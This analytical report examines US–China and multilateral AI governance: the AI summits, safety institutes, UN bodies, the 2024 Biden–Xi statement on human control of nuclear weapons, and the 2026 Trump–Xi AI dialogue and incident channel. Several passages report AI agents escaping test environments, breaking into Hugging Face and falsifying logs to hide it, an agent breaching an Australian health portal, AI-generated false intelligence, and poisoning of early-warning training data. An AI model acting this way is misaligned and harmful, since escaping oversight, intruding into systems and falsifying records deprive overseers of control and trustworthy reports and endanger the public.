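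Before the Seoul summit, some governments had already set a different kind of threshold, based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act applies extra duties above 10^25 operations, and Joe Biden's executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed agreements, describes such rules and treats computation as an initial filter for finding models that need closer examination. Computation is easier to measure than danger, but it does not show whether a model could escape oversight.

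A threshold based on capabilities would need tests that several governments trusted. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of instructions can significantly alter a model's results, and that testers cannot foresee every dangerous situation. They also describe the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that if a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, it is probably safe in that respect, but passing does not prove that it is dangerous. For instance, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to guide an amateur through making a weapon. Governments could therefore have missed the deadline even if they had all wanted to meet it.

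### The refusals in Paris

JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and objected to foreign governments tightening rules on American technology companies. He cautioned other countries against working with authoritarian governments on AI, which listeners generally took to mean China. The United States did not publish a detailed explanation for refusing to sign the declaration, so his speech is the best guide to its reasons.

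Britain gave almost the opposite reason from the United States for refusing to sign the Paris declaration. A government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States, though critics suspected it was. Britain joined separate Paris agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported the two refusals together, which makes them look more alike than the governments' explanations suggest.

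The refusals are weak evidence of whether either country still accepted the Bletchley passage on control, because the Paris text had no such passage. Britain's complaint is consistent with wanting a text closer to the one it had sponsored at Bletchley. Vance showed much less interest in the subject, but the United States did not withdraw from the Bletchley Declaration or dispute its account of the risks.

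The 58 countries that did sign praised the Bletchley summit without repeating its main warning, and none of them appears to have made that warning a condition of signing. A change of president was enough for the United States to treat the Bletchley text as a predecessor's project, whereas the 1963 pledge on weapons in orbit outlasted the leaders who made it.

China and the United States both still expressed some concern about control of AI in their own policy documents. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 warned that AI might one day escape human control. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work. It presented this research mainly as a way to make AI reliable enough for defence and other sensitive uses, rather than as a reason to limit development. The two governments share a baseline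 only in that neither denies that control is a problem, and they do not agree on what should be done about it.

### Institutes, joint tests and a shared report

The institutions that came out of the summits have lasted longer than the wording of the declarations. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, a British minister said the results of Bletchley included a report on the science of AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the world's first AI Safety Institute. The institute tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and researches ways to make them safer.

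Sunak had announced the UK institute a week before the summit, so the declaration did not create it. The United States announced its own during the summit. Hosting or attending probably gave both governments a reason to act by a particular date, which is a smaller effect than changing their policy. The Seoul leaders then endorsed the institutes and promised to encourage networks between them, in an annex published as the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In November 2024, nine countries and the EU, but not China, launched an international network in San Francisco.

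China also lacked an official national institute. Scholefield and colleagues cite research identifying five Chinese organisations, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, that together did similar work. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented abroad as a counterpart to other countries' institutes. The association gave foreign scientists a Chinese body to talk to, but it lacked the authority to test every Chinese frontier model.

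The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, with the companies' agreement. The wider network's first joint exercise was less demanding. It used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so no country had to reveal a secret model. The tests covered general knowledge, performance in several languages and the tendency to invent facts. They helped the institutes compare their methods but did not concern loss of control.

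The scientific report grew into the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, where ministers resolved to support future editions. The first full edition followed in January 2025, with contributions from 33 countries, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Both the United States and China nominated experts to its advisory panel. The report, which no single government had written, gave officials from rival countries a common account of the evidence and the disagreements about it. It may have done more to build a shared baseline than the Paris statement a few weeks later, although officials do not have to act on it.

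Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes as political priorities changed. Britain's became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Both continued to test models.

### What governments now expect to show each other

Governments were divided over testing from the start. At Bletchley, ten countries and the EU, but not China, joined leading Western AI companies in a separate text on working together to test new models, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). In the summit declaration, which China did join, governments only encouraged developers to be transparent and did not offer each other anything to inspect.

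Expectations did rise for companies. A leading Western developer now expects its own government, and sometimes a close ally, to ask for access to a new model before release. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments "must have the visibility to understand and assess what AI companies are doing". In the speech, published as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he described Britain's institute as working "hand in glove with the United States". He was asking companies to be open with governments, which is much easier to arrange than openness between rival governments.

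How much a test reveals depends on the tester's access to the model. Scholefield and colleagues distinguish "black-box" tests, in which the tester uses a model as any customer would, from tests that examine its inner workings, including the numerical weights that determine its behaviour. The more intrusive tests may require a security clearance, so an institute might be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. An international agreement would then depend on each country accepting the others' results. Britain and the United States could plausibly do this, but the United States would find it much harder to accept a Chinese institute's assurance about a Chinese model. None of the four declarations suggests how it could.

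The United States can already examine some Chinese models without Beijing's permission. In September 2025, its renamed institute published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download them. As under the 1963 pledge, one government can check on the other by its own means. But unlike a satellite in orbit, a model still inside a company is not visible to other governments. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments during an internal evaluation in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing released models would not have warned another government of this.

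### The United Nations track

The UN gives every country a say in AI governance, including the many that were not represented at Bletchley. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI, proposed by the United States, without a vote. The resolution promotes human oversight, but mainly as human review of automated decisions that affect someone, such as a refused loan. Such review would not help people stop a system that was resisting its operators.

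In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed to create two bodies that governments had promised the year before. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, with Yoshua Bengio as one co-chair. It assesses evidence on non-military AI and may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others to discuss policy, with its first meeting scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. The Assembly planned for the Dialogue to end with a summary by its co-chairs. Countries that would refuse to negotiate a text can still take part in discussions that end this way, but the summary cannot commit them to wording on control.

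The Security Council, which can issue binding decisions, had held formal meetings on AI in July 2023 and December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Its meeting of 23 September 2026, which France convened, was the first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The most concrete proposals came from outside government. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and secure channels for warning of threats. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for systems that would let states evaluate and verify frontier AI.

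Governments disagreed more. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", according to Anews' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026). He encouraged each country to make its own laws. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He also attacked unnamed powers for pursuing "digital hegemony", as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports. Russia's representative said that reducing AI's risks meant, above all, ensuring human control. He added that each state should decide on those controls itself, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language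 report.

Russia and the United States reached similar conclusions about who should make the rules, although only the Russian representative's argument started from human control. None of these accounts mentions a resolution or other agreed text from the meeting.

On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify its risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also records his call for "credible and independent oversight". The United States could veto any Council resolution that provided for this. A presidential statement, which is a weaker text, would also need US consent because the Council issues such statements by consensus.

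## The Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during an Asia-Pacific economic summit, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). The statement concerned a single decision and was narrower than the AI summit declarations, which covered the technology in general terms. Biden had nine weeks left in office, so the case also shows how well such an understanding survives a change of president.

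The two governments issued no common text and each put the sentence in its own readout, although *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) calls the result a joint statement. The same 13 words appear in both English versions, and diplomats must have agreed on them beforehand, so the understanding is closer to a joint statement than most overlapping readouts are.

### How the two governments got there

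The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader promise, in a paper for the 2022 NPT review conference, to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American Nuclear Posture Review repeated the commitment that October. In early May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar statement.

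American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May for their governments' first talks devoted to AI risks. Biden and Xi had agreed to hold them when they met at Woodside, California, the previous November. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. Sullivan writes that the meeting produced no significant results, although both sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. Neither government announced a date for a second round.

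Sullivan says the sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. He describes Chinese officials as "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would visibly depart from the Russian position if it agreed to talks with the United States on AI and nuclear security.

No Chinese official appears to have published an account of the negotiations comparable to Sullivan's, but the official readout, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), does show what China's distrust was about. Xi warned Biden that trust would suffer if the United States "always says one thing but does another". He also criticised "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's name for strict export controls on a few advanced technologies. The Lowy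 Institute reads the first remark as a warning to the incoming Trump administration and probably also a sign of frustration with Biden's. Sullivan presents Chinese scepticism as an obstacle that American diplomats had to overcome, whereas Beijing would probably have said that American conduct justified it.

Why China agreed is less clear. In September 2024, at a conference in Seoul separate from that May's AI summit, it had declined to endorse a document on military AI that included a line on human control of nuclear decisions. When a reporter in Lima asked whether Beijing had changed its position, Sullivan answered, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." But the Seoul document contained many other principles, and China may have refused to endorse it because of one of those.

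China had also halted its arms control talks with Washington in July 2024. Putting the sentence among the summit's results on AI may therefore have let both leaders comment on nuclear risk without resuming those talks.

### The readouts side by side

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) places the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons between two others on AI. The first Chinese readout contains only part of this passage. About three and a half hours later, the spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued a second account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which contains all of it.

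| What the leaders affirmed or stressed | American readout | Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Addressing the risks of AI systems** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Making AI safer** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **International cooperation and AI "for good"** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Prudence in developing military AI** | Yes | No | Yes |

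Beijing accepted the lines on AI risk and military AI but gave them less prominence, leaving them out of the first Chinese text. A line's absence from one government's readout is therefore weak evidence that the government disagreed with it.

The Chinese readout puts the sentence on nuclear weapons last in its main body, which the Lowy Institute sees as a possible sign of reluctance. This is weak evidence at most, because everything about AI comes near the end of the readout, after long passages on Taiwan and trade.

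Neither government mentioned AI in the sentence on nuclear weapons. Readers have to infer the connection from the surrounding sentences, though Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made it explicit with the phrase "human control, instead of AI". The original Chinese, which Han and Yang reported for Xinhua, is also slightly ambiguous. It can mean that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, or that the two countries should uphold a decision that humans control their use. The foreign ministry's English translation follows the first meaning.

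### What the sentence covers

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the network of systems that warn of an attack, help leaders weigh their options and carry their orders to the forces. The decision to use a nuclear weapon is one step in this process. Before a president sees anything, satellites may detect a launch, software may classify it as an attack and another program may rank the possible responses. If the president then gives the order, it is still consistent with the Lima wording because a human made the decision.

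The wording is therefore narrower than the earlier Western pledge, which also covered "informing" and "executing" the decision. Informing it plausibly includes early warning and intelligence analysis, and executing it includes sending the order. In Lima, the United States did not withdraw its broader pledge, but China did not join it.

Early warning matters because a leader may have only minutes to respond. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that did not exist. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. An AI system might have filtered out this error or made the false attack look more convincing. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that developers have little real data for training or testing such systems. An adversary could also corrupt the training data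 so that a system ignores a particular threat, and the flaw might go unnoticed until a crisis. They add that operators under pressure may rely too heavily on an AI recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's opinion.

Decision-support systems, which suggest courses of action, create a similar problem. War on the Rocks cites research in which some large language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. According to the same article, an AI system generated false intelligence that almost led the two countries into war in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran. A rule about who makes the final decision would not have kept that intelligence out of the system.

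The two governments did not define "human control" either. It could mean that a leader deliberates over the evidence, or that an officer has 30 seconds to approve what a machine proposes. The term is harder to apply to Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built in case an attack killed its leaders. Former Soviet officers have said that a small crew in a bunker could order retaliation, but that automatic sensors helped determine whether the crew had the authority to do so. Washington and Beijing could disagree about whether humans controlled that decision, and the Lima wording would not settle the disagreement.

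Neither side promised the other a way to check that humans remained in control. A government would be reluctant to show a rival its launch procedures, since the rival might learn how to disrupt them. Inspecting the software once would not be enough, because its owner could change it afterwards. Sullivan acknowledges that it is hard to discover everything an algorithm can do.

### Whether it was empty

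Nobody in either government had proposed letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, so the two leaders could seem to have ruled out something neither wanted. When a reporter asked how imminent the threat was, Sullivan said he did not think anyone was about to hand over control. He described a longer-term danger, that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces". "You need to start somewhere," he said, and he thought a straightforward principle was a good place to do so. In his 2026 essay he acknowledged that the statement may sound like "low-hanging fruit" but wrote that there is no such thing with the Chinese government on serious security matters.

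Sullivan negotiated the understanding, so he has an interest in presenting it as important. The length of the negotiations doesn't prove that the commitment was a major concession by China. Chinese officials may have delayed because they wanted something in return, or because they saw no need to hurry. As far as the public record shows, neither country had to change any weapon, procedure or research programme, so critics who call the statement empty are largely right about its effect on conduct.

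The argument is less convincing about diplomacy. Russia had opposed similar wording, but China agreed to the statement after refusing other American proposals on nuclear risk. Washington learned from this that Beijing would sometimes take a separate position from Moscow on a nuclear question. This was a small piece of information, but Washington would not have learned it if every nuclear power had been eager to endorse the statement.

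Sullivan distinguished arms control, which limits the number and location of weapons, from nuclear risk reduction, which tries to prevent mistakes and miscalculation. The understanding was a form of risk reduction. He said he was not predicting further steps, since China would have to choose whether to take them. He answered "No, obviously not" when asked whether Trump's team had given any assurance that it would carry out the agreement on AI.

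No second round of official AI talks appears to have taken place in 2025. In his January 2026 essay, Sullivan mentions no government meeting on AI after Geneva and Lima, and calls for the sustained, senior-level diplomacy he had hoped would follow. Experts from the two countries kept meeting unofficially, but they could not commit their governments.

### The votes in New York

Mexico took up the question at the UN General Assembly in the autumn of 2025. The resulting resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), took note of the Lima affirmation and urged other countries to make similar ones. It also went considerably further than Biden and Xi had. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems as a whole, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ensuring that these systems "will not autonomously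 initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asked governments to report voluntarily to relevant forums on how they put this into practice, as far as national security allowed. Rival states would still have no right to verify compliance, but they could ask questions about any published policy.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Although the resolution quoted the Biden–Xi sentence with approval, the United States voted against it and China abstained. Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea also voted against it, and India and Pakistan also abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it.

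According to Mennesson and Harjani, the United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the potential benefits of AI for NC3 systems, and China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. Pakistan wanted the text to cover more of the risks and recognise that nuclear states manage and disclose their systems differently. None of these reasons implies that a machine should decide on a launch, but the votes suggest that nuclear-armed governments are much less comfortable with a request to publish something than with a general principle.

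The American vote is poor evidence that Trump had abandoned Biden's position. Britain and France gave the same reason and had been making the same pledge since 2022, so a Biden administration might well have voted no too. Trump's influence is clearer in the vote on a broader resolution about military AI, which the Assembly's disarmament committee approved by 166 votes to 5 in November 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States had supported a similar text in 2024. This time it voted against, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, and warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The committee was proposing only three days of discussion in 2026, so the United States was objecting to what the process might lead to.

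### The 2026 NPT conference

NPT members had another chance to endorse human control when they met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) describes unusually broad early support for wording on human control of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Supporters included Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Cambodia stressed that no government could delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. Russia called the reference unnecessary, and the final draft left it out.

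Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. That may be true of Russia, but there is little evidence that it is true of the others. Rauf (2026), who is otherwise scathing about all five recognised nuclear powers, says in *The Bomb Wins Again* that only Russia had opposed the language in earlier drafts. If Rauf is right, the United States and China did not oppose it, which is consistent with their Lima understanding, though neither seems to have fought to keep it. The conference worked by consensus, so a single objection could be enough to remove the language.

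Even without Russia's objection, the wording would probably have had no formal effect, because the conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Its president cited a dispute over language on Iran as "a very important reason", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

### Whether a baseline outlived Biden

Neither the Trump administration nor China appears to have disowned the Lima sentence, so in this limited sense the two countries still share a baseline. On the American side, this owes little to the sentence itself. The armed forces already had a policy of keeping humans in the loop, and in December 2024 Congress added to the annual defence act a statement that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. A president who wanted to abandon that principle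 would have faced opposition at home even without Biden's agreement with Xi.

The understanding probably mattered more for China, because Beijing had made no comparable joint commitment before. China's 2026 sentence on keeping AI under human control is too general to show whether the nuclear commitment has become part of its nuclear policy. A Chinese nuclear policy document that repeated the 2024 sentence and explained how it applied to early warning would be better evidence.

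Support for the principle has also grown elsewhere. India, which had abstained in 2025, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 19 October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports. India's representative acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions", but the principle he endorsed covered only the decision to use the weapons, as in Lima. Governments seem able to agree fairly easily that humans should make that decision. The United States and China have yet to agree on how far the rule applies to the systems that warn leaders of an attack, and neither has offered to show the other how it keeps a human in charge.

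## What Trump and Xi agreed on AI in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In September their governments agreed in writing to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. After Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported an unwritten understanding about human involvement in military decisions. The two governments have not issued a joint statement on loss of control, although Xi twice called for keeping AI under human control.

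### How AI entered the trade talks

Trump's officials at first showed little interest in continuing the AI talks that the Biden administration had held with China in Geneva in 2024. This changed in the spring of 2026. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes quiet discussions before the Beijing summit about an emergency channel, after Anthropic's powerful new model, Mythos, had alarmed both governments.

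During the summit, Bessent said the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the delegations planned a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most capable systems. Such a protocol deals with misuse, not loss of control. Bessent thought Beijing wanted to talk because the United States was ahead in AI.

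Officials held the first session of the new AI dialogue in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both the dialogue and the trade negotiations. At the earlier talks in Geneva, officials from the US National Security Council and State Department had met with China's foreign ministry. That channel ended with the change of US president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

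The new arrangement puts AI on the agenda of senior officials who already meet regularly. It also means that disputes over tariffs and chips could affect the AI talks, and the trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027.

Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September for a three-day state visit. At the White House he said the two countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". Trump had said before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, and had dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax".

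### The two September texts

The White House published its account of the results late on 25 September as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council published a Chinese version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passage from both.

| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
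|---|---|---|
| **Name of the dialogue** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Purpose** | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" |
| **Next exchange** | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| **Incident channel** | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" |
| **Human control** | Not in the passage | Not in the passage |

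The English wording is almost identical apart from the names and the date, so diplomats had probably settled it together, as they did with the Biden–Xi sentence in Lima. The incident channel is missing from the passages of China's readout that War on the Rocks quotes, but it appears in the State Council's text. An outsider can therefore treat both the channel and the dialogue as agreed. Xi raised human control in his own remarks, but neither government included it in the AI commitments it quoted as a shared result.

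The difference over the date is small. A session in October would have fit the American wording but not the State Council's. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that China's Commerce Ministry used a third version, "before the end of November".

China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but it kept writing "artificial intelligence" rather than adopting the American name for the technology. The difference could matter if the governments ever draft rules for the channel, because many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. A rule on "SI incidents" would need a definition to make clear that it also covered today's models.

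### What the incident channel would need

Neither government has published rules for the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says it was unclear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. Earlier talks covered incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026).

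Companies own most frontier AI, so a government may not know about an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that each country would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then need a common threshold for passing reports to each other, and probably technical staff to handle them.

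Experts disagree about where the threshold should be. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She says both leaders should be told quickly if nuclear command systems were affected.

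The best-known incident of 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, would have met Triolo's threshold but possibly not Chan's. VOA also mentions a later case in which Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Under a rule limited to harm in the United States or China, Washington would not have had to tell Beijing about that breach, although an agent that can enter an Australian system might enter a Chinese one next.

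Warnings could also come too late. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but the company found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, so no warning from Washington could have prevented it. A late notice can still explain an incident, and this may be the channel's main use. A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China warns that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

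Suppose an American company's agent disabled the network of a Chinese port. Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered the attack. If Washington told Beijing that the company had lost control of the agent, and advised it on how to stop the agent, Beijing would have a reason to wait. But Washington would want to send the same message after an attack it had ordered, so Beijing would also want evidence, such as records of what the agent had done. Even if Washington shared those records honestly, they might not settle the matter, because the agent might have falsified them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

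A government also has reasons to keep quiet, since a notice would embarrass one of its companies and could reveal to a rival what the company's best models can do. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The channel would also depend on the other side answering. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

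The United States and China have so far agreed only that a channel should exist. Their agreement is non-binding, as was the Stockholm Document of 1986, but the Stockholm Document set exact thresholds and notice periods.

### Whether Washington has accepted "human control"

Xi used the phrase again in Shenzhen on 19 November, when he asked for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). No American text from the year's three summits appears to contain his sentence.

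The closest American wording is in a speech Bessent gave in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Like Xi's sentence, this applies to AI as a whole and not only to weapons. But Bessent was describing a subject for future talks and speaking for one government.

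Bessent had also named loss of control more directly. After the September summit, he said later discussions could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors and responses to uncontrollable autonomous AI agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. In May, the reported plan had concerned only the spread of capabilities to non-state actors. His remark is some evidence that the American view of what to discuss with China had widened, though he said only that the talks could cover loss of control.

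Trump's position is less clear. After Shenzhen he told Fox News that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not at the cost of "trillions of dollars of value". Back at the White House on 20 November, he announced that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). He sounded more open to regulation than he had in September. He did not describe the guardrails, so he may have meant only the understanding on military decisions. He has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

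The two governments therefore agree on less than their similar wording suggests. Both acknowledged in the September texts that advanced AI carries risks and that serious incidents in one country could concern the other. Their statements on human control are compatible, but they made them separately and have not agreed on a shared baseline.

### The understanding on military decisions

In his CNBC interview of 20 November, Bessent gave three descriptions of what the leaders had agreed about military AI: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

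The first of these rules covers every military decision, while the other two apply only to major ones, and the last only to how an operation begins. Some warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically. Using one would break the first rule, unless the sailor who switched it on counts as involved, but would probably not break the others. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who chooses each target or one who approves a list of 200 targets that an AI system has drawn up.

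The Lima understanding covered only nuclear weapons, but it required human "control", and both governments published it. VOA found that no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks contained the military understanding. The Epoch Times asked the White House for more detail but had received no answer by publication. Xinhua's account includes only Xi's broader sentence about human control.

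The understanding probably required little of the United States. A 2012 Pentagon directive, updated in 2023, already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States is also expanding its use of autonomous weapons. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to develop the military's AI and drones. This expansion would fit all of Bessent's formulations if a person started each operation, whatever the machines decided afterwards.

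Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supports the idea of a limit but thinks it could fail. He told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. Unless governments define which decisions humans must make, he said, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever a machine recommends. He added that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or worsen a war were still lacking.

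Compliance would also be very hard to observe from outside. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look the same on radar, and neither government has offered to explain how it keeps a person involved. American law might eventually give Beijing more information than Bessent's interview does. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgment as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress has not passed them.

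### Competition over chips and the lead

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware. Bessent told CNBC that remote access "has been curtailed", according to The Straits Times. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

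The rules are poor evidence of willingness to negotiate, because they restrict China and not American laboratories. American officials argued against holding back. Bessent said "We must stay ahead," and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". In principle, a larger American lead could make holding back easier, because Washington would worry less about China catching up. Bessent argued that American laboratories at the frontier are the best defence against attackers who use Chinese models. In this argument, he treated foreign misuse as a reason to develop AI quickly and left out the danger that an American laboratory might lose control of its own system.

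Xi has not publicly offered a limit on Chinese AI development either. At the White House he said both countries had a responsibility "to develop and manage AI for good". His foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, which Washington rejects. Neither the September texts nor the published accounts of Shenzhen contain a proposal to pause or slow frontier AI.

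Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". If he is right, this helps explain why the leaders could agree on it, since a rule that a person must help launch a major operation does not stop either country from training a larger model.

China suspended arms control talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, but it did not end the AI talks over the chip rules. It complained about the rules and still promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The article's explanation is that Chinese officials blame divisions within the American administration for the restrictions and see good relations with Trump as the best way to prevent more of them. If so, Beijing kept the AI dialogue going to protect the wider relationship, and not necessarily because it values the dialogue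 for its own sake.

### What the two sides might show each other

Bessent also made the most specific offer of openness in his speech of 10 November. He said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Only the American side appears to have described this plan in public, and the two countries have not published any agreed practices since.

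Exchanging testing methods is a modest step, because a government could explain how it tests whether a model will try to avoid being switched off without revealing how any model scored. Sharing scores would be a larger step. Letting the other country's experts test an unreleased model would be a far larger one, since it would expose a company's most valuable property to a rival.

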